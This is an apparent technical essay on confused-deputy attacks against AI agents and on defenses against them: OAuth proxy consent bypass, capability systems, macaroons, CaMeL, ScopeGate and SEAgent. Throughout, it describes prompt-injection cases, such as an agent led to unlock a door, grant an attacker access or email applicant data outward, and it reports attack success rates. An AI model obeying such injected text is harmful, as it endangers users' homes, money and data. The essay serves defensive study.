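The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy that can arise from these logins. Some MCP servers are proxies that pass requests to another company's service, such as a file store. The proxy may have many clients, but it uses a single client ID with the file store, so the file store cannot tell the proxy's clients apart.

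When a user first connects through the proxy, the file store shows a consent prompt and records the user's consent in a browser cookie. An attacker can later register a new client with the proxy and persuade the same user to follow a link. The file store recognizes the proxy's ID and the user's cookie, so it skips the prompt. The proxy then sends the authorization code to the attacker, who can exchange it for access to the user's files.

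The user approved one client, but the file store recorded consent for the proxy. The proxy is the deputy because it relies on the user's approval of that client to obtain access for an attacker. The attack involves no language model, so training models to recognize malicious text would not prevent it.

The specification requires the proxy to obtain consent for each client before it sends the user to the other service. The proxy must record which clients each user has approved. The consent page must name the client, list the permissions it requests and show where the authorization code or token will go. That destination must match the registered address exactly. The proxy must set the cookie that marks the request as approved only after the user approves it, since otherwise an attacker could bypass the consent page.

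The attack relies on dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register itself with the proxy. The July revision deprecated this in favor of identifying each client by a web address that holds its details. Proxies may still support the old method for compatibility, and the attack still applies to those that do.

A related rule forbids token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. The receiving service may treat the token as checked when the server never checked it, and its logs may attribute the request to the wrong program. An MCP server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* also requires a server to use a separate token when it calls another service. This keeps each service's permissions separate, but the new token does not by itself identify the client or agent that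 made the original request.

### How A2A passes a task to another agent

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, currently at version 1.0, covers communication between independent agents that may come from different companies, whereas MCP was designed for an agent that uses a tool. A2A agents can cooperate without revealing their models, tools or reasoning, so an agent that sends a request has limited means of finding out how the recipient will decide what to do with it.

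An exchange begins with an agent card, a file in which an operator describes its agent. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* lists the card's fields, which include the agent's name, provider, address and supported login methods. Suppose the lock agent offers, in its card, to manage the doors of a house. Another agent, the client, reads the card and chooses how to connect. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, which supports open standards for agents, the client uses the first connection method on the card that it supports and stops if it supports none.

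The client then logs in using the method the card requires and sends a message. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* explains that the receiving agent can answer at once or create a task whose status the client can follow. A request to unlock a door might get an immediate answer, while a request for a report might become a task that ends with a finished document.

Version 1.0 of the specification lets a client list its existing tasks, but only those it is authorized to see. A client must also state the protocol version with each request, or the other agent treats the request as version 0.3. These rules are mandatory, but signing the agent card is optional. The Agentic AI Foundation article warns that "an unsigned agent card is a suggestion", because an attacker may be able to publish a false card and receive requests meant for another agent.

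A signature would help a client confirm that it had found the real lock agent, but it would not help the lock agent in Ji and colleagues' example, where the danger came from the client. That lock agent needs to authenticate whoever sends a message and have a rule about what that sender may request.

### Which agent is calling, and for whom

Authenticating the sender of a request does not always identify the person who wanted the action. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* distinguishes the user, the client that acts for the user and the remote agent. The program that logs in may be a coordinator that works for many people, in which case its login proves only that the coordinator sent the request. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, likewise points out that a typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and an application.

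In the door example, a secure login would let the lock agent verify that a message came from the search agent, which would help if the lock agent had a rule against opening doors for search agents. But if the homeowner uses a general assistant that sometimes has good reason to unlock the door, the lock agent would need evidence that the homeowner had asked for the door to be unlocked this time.

Requiring the homeowner to log in would not be enough either, because the attack could happen while the homeowner is logged in and looking up a recipe. A complete check would have to establish which agent is calling, whom it is acting for, and what that person has allowed for this task.

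| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own login | Which agent or service is calling | Who wanted the action |
| The user's login | Who the user is | Whether the user wanted this action |
| An OAuth token | What a client may do at one service | Which task the permission was for |
| A signed agent card | Who published the description | Whether the agent is entitled to a particular action |

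Safin and colleagues tested a version of this distinction. In some trials, their executor required each approval to have a digital signature tied to the task. When the attacker had the signing key, the signature check alone gave no more protection than no checks. A separate policy on permitted actions stopped every unsafe task. They ran this comparison only once for each of the 60 tasks, and they took the policy's answers from the same labels they used to score the results. A policy written without those labels also stopped all the unsafe tasks in their main experiment.

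The signature should still help against an attacker without the key, who could not forge an approval. It shows where the approval came from, but someone still has to decide what the signer may approve. In the invoice example, the orchestrator could correctly sign a request to the finance agent for a payment that the user never authorized.

Authenticating each connection does not close this gap in either protocol. *Delegation Without Trust* found that MCP does not narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another or record the chain of delegation. Delegated tokens that include the user's limits could do both, but every service along the way would have to understand and enforce those limits.

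Ensuring that agents pass on a task's limits is harder when they belong to different organizations. Reid and colleagues distinguish among systems governed by one organization, systems in which several organizations share rules, and systems with no common authority. A company can require its own agents to pass on a task's limits, but it cannot impose that rule on another company's agent unless that company agrees. One owner's phone may have agents from several companies, so the owner depends on those companies to support the same checks.

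### What applies on one device

Many of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization rules do not apply when an agent and its tools run on the same computer. A client can start a local server itself and communicate with it through standard input and output (stdio), a direct channel between the two programs. The specification recommends that these connections not use its OAuth rules. The server should instead take its credentials from its environment, which is the settings and other information it can access when it starts.

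The table shows how the main rules differ. Some rules depend on MCP's authorization system, and for those, "Required" in the middle column means required if the server uses that system.

| Protection | Server reached over HTTP | Local server using stdio |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization under MCP's OAuth rules | Optional | Should not be used |
| Checking that a token was issued for this server | Required | Does not apply |
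| Requesting only the scopes that the work needs | Recommended | Does not apply |
| Access controls on tools | Required | Required |
| A person who can refuse tool calls | Recommended | Recommended |
| Distrusting annotations from untrusted servers | Required | Required |

Model Context Protocol guidance recommends stdio for local servers because it limits access to one client. A server that only one client can reach has less need to verify who is calling. A local server that uses HTTP may be open to other programs on the computer, so the guidance recommends a token or another restriction on who can connect.

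A direct stdio channel protects only the last connection, between an agent's client and its server. If the lock agent controls the door through a local server, stdio can prevent the search agent from contacting that server directly. The search agent can still ask the lock agent to unlock the door. The specification requires servers to have "proper access controls", but the door server's only caller is the lock agent's client, so checking the caller would not stop the request.

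Local servers can themselves be dangerous. If a client offers one-click installation, it must show the exact command that will run and get the user's approval. The guidance recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox with few permissions. Approval at installation does not settle later requests. A homeowner who installs a lock server has agreed to let the lock agent use it, but has not decided which other agents may ask the lock agent to open the door.

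A2A does not automatically fill this gap. Agents within a framework such as AutoGen can exchange messages without A2A, as they did in the door example, and its login and version rules then have no effect. Developers could require each local agent to use A2A and log in. But if all the agents ran under the owner's account, one might be able to read another's login credentials from a file and use them. The lock agent would then receive a request with a trusted agent's valid login, even though a different agent had sent it.

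## Capabilities: attaching the permission to the request

The search agent only had to send words to get the door opened, because the lock agent supplied the permission. In a capability system, the requester hands over the permission together with the request, so it can't pass on a permission it lacks.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use the resource it names, and it is the solution Hardy settled on. A file name only identifies the file, so the operating system has to check an access-control list before allowing access. With a capability, the system checks that the reference is genuine and allows the operation, without looking up who is asking.

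Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names. Since `cp` has to open the files itself, it needs access to any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens both files, then gives `cat` their file descriptors, which are references to open files. On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with all of the user's permissions, but it could do this job with just the two descriptors.

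### Hardy's compiler with capabilities

Hardy's remedy for the compiler works in the same way:

1. The operators give the compiler a capability to write to the statistics file.
2. A user who runs the compiler gives it a capability to the file that should receive the debugging output.
3. The compiler writes the statistics with its own capability.
4. It writes the debugging output with the user's capability.

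The compiler now accepts a capability where it used to accept a file name, so knowing the billing file's name no longer helps a user write to it. The user has no capability to the billing file. Neither does the compiler, since it no longer needs permission to write to the whole directory. The statistics file is also safe from the user, though a programmer's mistake could still make the compiler use the wrong capability.

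Tymshare first tried a less drastic fix, a system call named "switch hats" that let the compiler choose whether to act on its own authority or the user's. Opening the billing file on the user's authority would then have failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and permissions for things other than files needed similar treatment. The rules for opening a file had also been growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

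He reports that capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems with access lists and performed very well. He gives no measurements, and he was an architect at the company behind one such system, KeyKOS.

### Obtaining, narrowing and withdrawing a capability

Most capability systems follow the object-capability model, which treats programs, files and devices alike as objects that send messages along references. An object can obtain a reference in four ways:

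- It has the reference when the system starts.
- It creates another object and receives the first reference to it.
- Its creator gives it some of the creator's own references.
- Another object that can reach both of them sends it the reference in a message.

Miller and Shapiro sum up these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of programs, nothing inside either group can create one. Someone could therefore trace references to check whether a newly installed search agent can ever reach a lock agent, without reading either agent's prompt.

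The same rules let an agent pass on only part of its access, which is called attenuation. An assistant that can read and edit its owner's calendar might create a small program that reports only whether a given hour is free, and give a travel-booking agent a reference to that program. The booking agent cannot read the calendar entries because it has no reference to the calendar itself.

The intermediary also lets the assistant withdraw access. The assistant keeps a second reference, which it can use to tell the intermediary to stop forwarding messages. The travel agent still holds its capability afterwards, but the capability no longer gives it access. If the travel agent had passed the capability on to a hotel's agent, that agent would lose access too. *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, uses this method, which dates from 1974, to answer critics' long-standing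 objection that nobody can take a capability back once a program holds it.

Another objection was that any program can give away its capabilities, so nobody can confine them to a group. Miller and colleagues reply that a program can pass a capability only to something it already has a reference to. This is true only if the system keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data. If a capability is just a string of characters, a program can send it anywhere it can send text.

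### The dispute over access-control lists

Security students often learn that access-control lists and capabilities are two ways of storing the same table. Each row is a user or program, each column is a resource, and each cell shows what that user or program may do with that resource. An access-control list stores a column with the resource, and a capability system stores a row with the program.

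Miller and colleagues argue that this comparison leaves out the cause of confused deputies. The table does not show how a program specifies which resource to use. With access-control lists, the program has to name the resource separately from the permission to use it, so the two can come from different parties. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name, while the permission came from the license.

Making programs choose which permission to use helps somewhat, because a careful compiler could then keep its own permission separate from the user's. But a careless program would still use the wrong one, and Miller and colleagues compare it to someone who tries every key on the ring until the door opens. They think the best protection is a system in which nobody can refer to a resource without also presenting the right to use it.

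Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) makes the broader claim that access-control lists cannot make correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. Close's web examples include cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the user's browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the login cookie, so the site cannot tell that the request came from the page and not the user.

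The best reply to Close is that a system can retain the information, as Quire did on Android by attaching the chain of callers to each request. With the same scheme, Hardy's compiler could not have overwritten the billing file while the user was in the chain. To write its statistics, the compiler would have had to drop the user from the chain, much as it switched between the user's authority and its own at Tymshare. Close's argument therefore applies to systems that check only the immediate caller against a permission list, as ordinary desktop systems and most of Android do.

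Keeping the chain of callers helps only if the system can tell them apart. Close, quoted in van Kesteren (2009), pointed out that small programs from different sources may run in one web page, where the browser treats them all as the same site. Two agents running under one user account pose the same problem.

In *Do capabilities work?*, Leichter (2015) accuses Miller and colleagues of choosing examples that favor capabilities. His own example is a rule that only people who currently work in a certain area may open a file. An access-control list can apply the rule each time someone tries to open the file. A capability system would have to find and disable capabilities whenever someone changed jobs, or put a check in front of the file, which amounts to a hidden access list. Gutmann (2015) adds that solutions that work in theory may not work in practice.

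Leichter's example shows that access lists are better suited than capabilities to standing rules about who may use something, but access lists still have the problem Hardy described. A phone could use a list to record which agents may ever send messages for the owner, and a capability to identify which conversation the owner meant in a particular request.

### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

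Miller (2009) wrote, during an argument over web standards, that he knew of no paper answering the capability community's analysis of the confused deputy. Rajani, Garg and Rezk answered it formally in 2016 in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proving that capabilities prevent some of these attacks but not all.

Their proof needed a definition of a safe program. Let r be any stored item that the attacker wants to change. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for every such r:

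- The final contents of r are the same whatever the attacker does.
- The attacker could have written those contents to r without the deputy.

On its own, the definition would forbid a compiler from charging users by the size of their programs, because a user can influence the bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let programmers mark parts of a program that are meant to act on a user's input. These marks serve the same purpose as Gallo's entitlement to cause an action.

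Capabilities stop the attack on Hardy's compiler because the attacker has to supply the reference. They don't help when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. For example, an attacker may send a harmful value to a web server that is allowed to store it in a database. An attacker can also influence which of two permitted actions a program takes. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent every attack if trusted code, apart from the marked parts, never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change. They acknowledge that this restriction makes a programming language useless for almost all practical purposes.

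Part of the disagreement is over the definition of a confused deputy. In a 2026 discussion that Miller started, Alan Karp said that a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". This definition excludes the web server case, and capabilities handle the cases it covers very well. For someone deciding what an agent may do on a phone, the web server case matters as much as the compiler case, because an agent spends most of its time turning other people's text into values.

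Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance instead. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to store the value anywhere that source could not have changed directly. A version with less overhead follows values as a program copies them but ignores their influence on which branch the program takes. The full version tracks both and stops every attack that fits the definition, without the severe restriction on trusted code.

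Full tracking works poorly with a language model. Once the model reads a single untrusted email, every later output would need the untrusted label, because any of it might depend on that email.

### Capabilities in operating systems

Miller and Shapiro observe that ordinary systems already support capabilities as file descriptors, and that capability systems differ mainly in removing the other way of getting access. Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, lets a program impose this restriction on itself. The program opens what it needs, then enters a mode in which it can no longer reach files through the system's global names. After that, it can use only descriptors it already holds or receives from another program, and it can limit each descriptor to particular operations, such as reading. Someone has to adapt each program so that it obtains its descriptors in time.

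The seL4 kernel uses capabilities throughout and keeps them in protected tables. A program refers to an entry in its own table by number, so guessing another number cannot give it a right it was never granted. A program can copy a capability with fewer rights and later revoke the copies made from it. The kernel's developers proved mathematically that its code matches its specification. The proof covers how the kernel handles capabilities, but a program running on the kernel can still use a genuine capability for the wrong purpose.

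Android's pending intents are similar. The hijacking attacks of 2011 exposed the risk that whoever receives any such reference can use it.

Dawoud (2018), in *OS Support For Capabilities In Android*, built a prototype that adds capabilities to Binder, the part of Android that carries messages between processes. Each capability gives access to a system service and encodes rights based on the permissions the user has granted. The kernel prevents apps from forging capabilities. Different parts of an app can hold different rights, so a third-party library need not get all of the app's rights. Dawoud reports that the prototype was no slower overall and was faster in some cases.

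The prototype was also meant to offer a way to stop confused deputy attacks through functions that a deputy exposes on purpose, which Android still leaves developers to prevent. A map app could use its caller's capability to request the phone's location. But the map app would normally also have its own capability, and Felt and colleagues' old objection was that a badly written deputy may present its own instead of the caller's.

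### Tokens that each agent can narrow

An agent that calls a service on another computer cannot rely on a single kernel to protect its references. It can send a token instead, and some kinds of token let each holder add restrictions before passing them on. Macaroons do this with a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key with a message to produce a code that nobody can compute without the key. The service that issues the token keeps a secret key K and computes:

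s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Here id identifies the token. Each holder who adds a restriction cᵢ replaces the code with a new one, using the old code as the key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Suppose an orchestrator has a token for its owner's inbox:

1. The orchestrator adds the restriction "read only" and gives the token to an agent that summarizes invoices.
2. That agent adds "expires in ten minutes" and gives the token to a search tool.
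3. The tool sends the mail service the token's id, both restrictions and the latest code.
4. The mail service recomputes the codes from K. It refuses the request if the last code doesn't match or if the request breaks either restriction.

The search tool cannot remove "read only", because it would need an earlier code that it never received. Nobody has to contact the mail service to add a restriction.

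Other formats use signed certificates. An SPKI certificate, for example, names a resource and the kind of access. Miller and colleagues note that a deputy also needs to know which request a certificate belongs to, and that SPKI has no specific way to link the two. Without that link, an agent working on several tasks might use one task's certificate for another. In the 2026 discussion, Karp pointed out that macaroons and a certificate format called zcaps list the delegated permissions and identify the resource. Miller counted zcaps as a capability system and macaroons as close to one.

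Such tokens would prevent the payment in the invoice example only if the payment service required a token that came from the user's task. If the finance agent also has its own standing credential, it can ignore a read-only token from the orchestrator and pay with that credential. The developer therefore has to remove the standing credential or restrict it to work that the finance agent does on its own behalf.

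Tokens are also strings, so they lack the separation between capabilities and data that Miller and colleagues rely on. If a token appears in a model's context, injected text may cause the model to send it to an attacker. The software around the model can instead keep the token out of the context and attach it to calls itself, as Anthropic's cloud sessions do with the user's GitHub login.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

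A programmer could attach different permissions to separate lines of code in Hardy's compiler, but a language model normally has no such lines. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, creates them by having a model write a program before it reads anything untrusted.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works, using a request to tell Bob about a meeting:

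1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program will read a chat channel, find Bob's email address in the messages and send him the time.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the channel's messages in a variable without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
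4. The interpreter labels the address with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

A malicious message in the channel cannot add a step that deletes files, because the model that writes the steps never receives it. The message can at most change the address. CaMeL's developers call the labels capabilities, but the labels restrict what the program may do with a value, whereas a program gains access by holding one of Hardy's capabilities.

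On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, CaMeL was substantially more secure than limiting the agent's tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's task after that text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes that evaluation, describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that Python's flexible features make it hard to analyze a plan before running it and to guarantee where information will flow. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT does analyze plans in advance. It converts the program into a map of every path it could take, then checks the paths against rules such as:

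AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids any transfer in which untrusted data supplied the recipient or the amount. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model the offending path before any tool has run, so the model can try again. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

### When untrusted data supplies the argument

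Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL in a smart home. The owner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker had added text to the message that made the second model return a different ID, so the agent gave the attacker access without any change to the plan.

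This gets around the separation of the two models, though Ji and colleagues present it as a way around CaMeL as a whole. CaMeL's developers had already shown that the separation alone may not stop an attacker from changing the inputs to a correctly chosen tool, so they added labels and policies. A policy like CaMeLoT's rule for money would have blocked any grant of access to an ID that came from an untrusted message.

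A policy that refused IDs taken from messages would also have refused the honest request, because the owner had told the agent to take the ID from the message. Refusing only IDs from unknown senders would be less disruptive, but it would not help if the attacker could alter a message from the daughter. The policy could require the ID to match one the owner had saved for her, or the software could show the owner the ID and where it came from. CaMeL can enforce any of these rules, but somebody has to foresee that this input matters and decide which rule to apply.

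Screen agents are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model write all the branches in advance, with an action for each state the screen might be in, so that text on the screen cannot add an action. But an attacker can still disguise the screen so that the agent follows a branch the attacker prefers, such as one that leads to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and conclude that preventing it requires additional defenses. Rajani and colleagues' lower-overhead form of tracking doesn't prevent it either.

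### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL's protection can also disappear when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent their own copies of CaMeL, all using GPT-5.2 and without any policies. They asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

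The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans. The orchestrator then included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the details to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, every system whose agents call one another this way has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

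The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request in two. The notification agent's planning model would read "send this summary to Julie", while the summary itself arrives separately, with its labels, as a value the planning model cannot see. The labels stay with the data as it passes from one agent to the next, just as a narrowed token's limits stay with the permission.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Because separate copies already stopped nearly all attacks, the benchmark is weak evidence of how much multi-CaMeL adds. The job applicant demonstration is better evidence that it is needed. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

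### Choosing among genuine capabilities

Suppose an owner gives an assistant capabilities to message a partner, an employer and a landlord. An email from a stranger cannot make the assistant message anyone else. But if the model reads the email before choosing a recipient, the email may lead it to send a medical letter to the employer. Checking that the capabilities are genuine would not catch the mistake, because the assistant holds all three legitimately.

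Miller and colleagues say that a deputy has to remember what each capability is for from the time it receives it. A compiler does this in its code. If an assistant keeps the purposes in its model's context, the stranger's email can contradict them.

Giving the assistant only the capabilities the current task needs makes a wrong choice less likely and less harmful. If the owner says "send this letter to my partner", the software can supply one capability, so the model has nothing to choose. CaMeL achieves a similar result by fixing the recipient in the plan before either model reads the letter. Neither method works for a request such as "reply to whoever wrote about the leak", because the agent has to read the messages to find out whom the owner means.

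## Checking each action before it is carried out

Software can check an action just before a tool carries it out, even when nobody can fix the action's details in advance. By then the model has picked a tool and filled in the inputs, so a program can compare the specific payment or message with a rule, whatever text led the model to it. Surapani and colleagues argue that systems should authorize each action at this point instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

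### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

Agent frameworks commonly control agents through tool exposure, which means deciding which tools an agent can see. Per-call authorization decides whether a particular call may run, given its inputs and who requested it. It is sensible to hide the refund tool from an agent that never handles refunds, but a customer-support agent needs that tool, and tool exposure doesn't limit whose account the agent sends money to. Checking the format of the inputs doesn't help either, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's.

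Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked for anything that checks the values a model has chosen before a tool acts on them. By default, all three control which tools are exposed to the model, which the paper calls "capability gating" (unrelated to Hardy's capabilities), but none authorizes the values.

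LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model named, usually check the form of the inputs, and run the tool. Developers can add a human approval step, but there is none by default. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's inputs. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an error message to the model and doesn't treat the attempt as a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the kinds of action available and use a key with limited permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplied.

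Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and could not examine Stripe's own remote server, which may make further checks. The paper treats the gap as a design that leaves authorization to developers, not as a vulnerability in a particular product. To show what happens if developers leave it out too, Mellafe Zuvic used an imitation payment system and fed LangChain a prepared model output that called for changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change, and LlamaIndex did the same.

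Because the output was prepared, the demonstration does not show how often a real model would produce it. A separate test of 27 models gives some idea. When planted text presented an unauthorized action as part of the user's task, the 12 cheaper models attempted it 60.3% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models attempted it 18.9% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. One author wrote all the scenarios, and each involved a single exchange, so the averages may not carry over to longer tasks.

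### ScopeGate's checks

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools. It compares each proposed call with a policy in this order:

1. **Scope:** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Allowed values:** Each input that the policy restricts must have a value on its list, such as a verified account.
3. **Money ceiling:** A payment or refund must be an ordinary number between zero and the limit.
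4. **Repeat protection:** Where the policy requires it, the call must come with an idempotency key, an identifier that helps a service recognize a repeated request. Trusted software supplies the key, not the model.
5. **Default denial:** Only a call that passes every check may run. An error during checking counts as a failure.

In the demonstration, the payout tool was on the list, so the call passed the scope check. But the attacker's account was not among the verified accounts, so ScopeGate denied the call and the tool never ran.

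The money check shows why a rule should state what is acceptable instead of what is not. An early version refused any amount greater than the ceiling, but it let through the special computer value "not a number", because that value is not greater than anything. The current version accepts only finite numbers within the allowed range.

ScopeGate's protection depends on the model having no control over the policy. Injected text can change the account in a proposed call but not the list that ScopeGate checks it against. If the model also wrote the list, injected text could corrupt both. Mellafe Zuvic says operators should not use model output at any stage, whether to draft the policy beforehand or to update it during a conversation. This separation also helps if someone has tampered with the model itself, because ScopeGate treats a bad call the same way whatever caused it.

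Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways around the checks, including look-alike characters, altered tool names and wrong data types. None worked against the corrected version. A model then played the attacker for 40 rounds, receiving ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized calls, nine malformed ones and two legitimate ones. ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized calls. In a test for false denials, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

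Comparing values with a fixed list should produce roughly these attack results, so they mainly show that the program has no coding errors of the kinds tested. The test of false denials is too small to settle much. If ScopeGate wrongly blocked one legitimate call in ten, ten trials would still show no false denials about a third of the time. The legitimate calls in the test also stayed within the policy, so it did not cover cases such as a payment to a genuine new supplier, which would fail until an operator added the supplier's account.

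ScopeGate's published procedure does not check who requested the action. If the policy lets the lock agent open the front door, ScopeGate would allow the call whether the homeowner or the search agent had asked for it. To prevent the door attack, a developer would need different policies for different requesters and a reliable way to tell them apart. The procedure also checks each call separately, so many refunds below the ceiling could add up to a large loss. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combined effects among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

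### Rules about the path a request took

SEAgent, Ji and colleagues' defense, accounts for who originated a request. While agents work on a task, it maintains a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with arrows showing how information passes between them. Quire kept a similar record of calls between Android apps, but SEAgent evaluates the path using labels instead of comparing permissions.

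| Labeled item | Label | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on | Local, external, physical |
| Tool | Type of action | Read, write, execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high |
| Tool or database | Privacy of its contents or output | General, personal |
| Tool, agent or database | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |

An agent is "unfiltered" if nobody has verified it, and a tool or database is "unfiltered" if nobody has verified the text it returns. A rule combines a path with conditions on these labels and specifies whether SEAgent allows the action, denies it or asks the user. Rules can also restrict a tool's inputs, for example by limiting which addresses the tool may contact. SEAgent applies the most specific rule that matches, and allows the action if none does.

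The rule that stops the door request is:

deny if A → … → B, where integrity(A) = unfiltered and sensitivity(B) ≠ low

Here A is an agent and B is a tool. SEAgent applies the rule as follows:

1. Before any request, the search agent receives the label "unfiltered" because nobody verified it, and the unlocking tool receives "high" sensitivity.
2. The homeowner asks for a web search, and SEAgent records an arrow from the homeowner to the search agent.
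3. The search agent asks the lock agent to open the door, which adds another arrow.
4. The lock agent tries to call the unlocking tool. SEAgent finds the search agent upstream of it, denies the call and warns the homeowner.

The outcome is the same even if the lock agent's model is completely misled. But the rule would not apply if the search agent were verified and had read a malicious search result. A different rule covers that case by denying a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity when unfiltered text from an external tool appears earlier in the chain of steps leading to that action.

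SEAgent clears both its graph and the agent's memory after each round. If it kept the whole graph, a web search in the morning could make an unrelated request in the afternoon look suspicious. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction planted in the morning could remain in the agent's memory and take effect later with no visible source. After the clearing, a separate model selects the earlier messages and results that the next request needs, and SEAgent restores them along with the arrows showing where they came from.

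### What SEAgent's results cover

On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. IsolateGPT, an earlier defense that runs each tool in its own compartment under a central planner, let 0.82% succeed. SEAgent also stopped every attack in a test that planted instructions in databases. In the same test, attacks on IsolateGPT succeeded 43% to 55% of the time when the planted text reached its planner.

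These tests measure prompt injection against a single agent. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so they demonstrated their confused deputy defense only with a case study of the door request. The case study shows that the rule matches the attack it was written for, but not how often it would stop other attacks or how many legitimate requests between agents it would block.

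Ji and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work using API-Bank, a set of tasks that require one or more tools. "Correct" in the table is the share of tool calls that matched the expected answer.

| Measure | Tools needed | No defense | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct | 2 | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct | 3 or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
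| False denials | 1 | – | 5.26% | 0% |
| False denials | 2 | – | 18.31% | 0% |
| False denials | 3 or more | – | 5.88% | 5.13% |
| Time per task | 1 | 10.80 s | 21.98 s | 9.00 s |
| Time per task | 2 | 10.43 s | 34.08 s | 11.16 s |
| Time per task | 3 or more | 15.54 s | 64.42 s | 12.79 s |

SEAgent's effect on performance looks small here, but its memory component was switched off. With memory on, in a different version of the test, average correctness fell from 72.97% without a defense to 68.29%, and correctness on tasks with two tools fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. Tasks with one or two tools took about three times as long. Ji and colleagues attribute much of the extra time to the benchmark's short conversations, where the memory component adds work without saving any.

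The low rate of false denials also comes from a different benchmark than the 0% attack rate. AgentDojo includes tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in an email or on a web page, and SEAgent's rule against acting on unfiltered text could block those tasks too. The published AgentDojo results give only attack success, so they don't show how much useful work SEAgent blocked.

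Ji and colleagues ran SEAgent with groups of five and nine agents on mortgage and travel tasks. These groups achieved the users' and system's goals somewhat more often than undefended groups. But the tools in this test were simulated and had too little detail to label, so the researchers skipped both labeling and policy enforcement. The improvement therefore reflects the memory component. The decision step took less than a hundredth of a second.

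### Labels, defaults and actions that the checks never see

If a tool is labeled wrongly, a SEAgent rule may not apply to it. Ji and colleagues had a model label 80 tools and compared its labels with people's. Agreement was 0.95 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, but only 0.77 for sensitivity. The model gave a tool that opens web pages "low" sensitivity, while people chose "moderate" because the tool could lead users to phishing sites. With the lower label, the rule for unverified agents would never apply to that tool. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend that people review the labels.

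Changing a label to avoid false denials can also remove protection. Both false denials in the API-Bank test occurred after an agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that, in practice, the Wikipedia tool could be labeled as trusted, which would allow both tasks. But strangers can edit Wikipedia, and text planted there could then prompt the same actions without triggering the rule.

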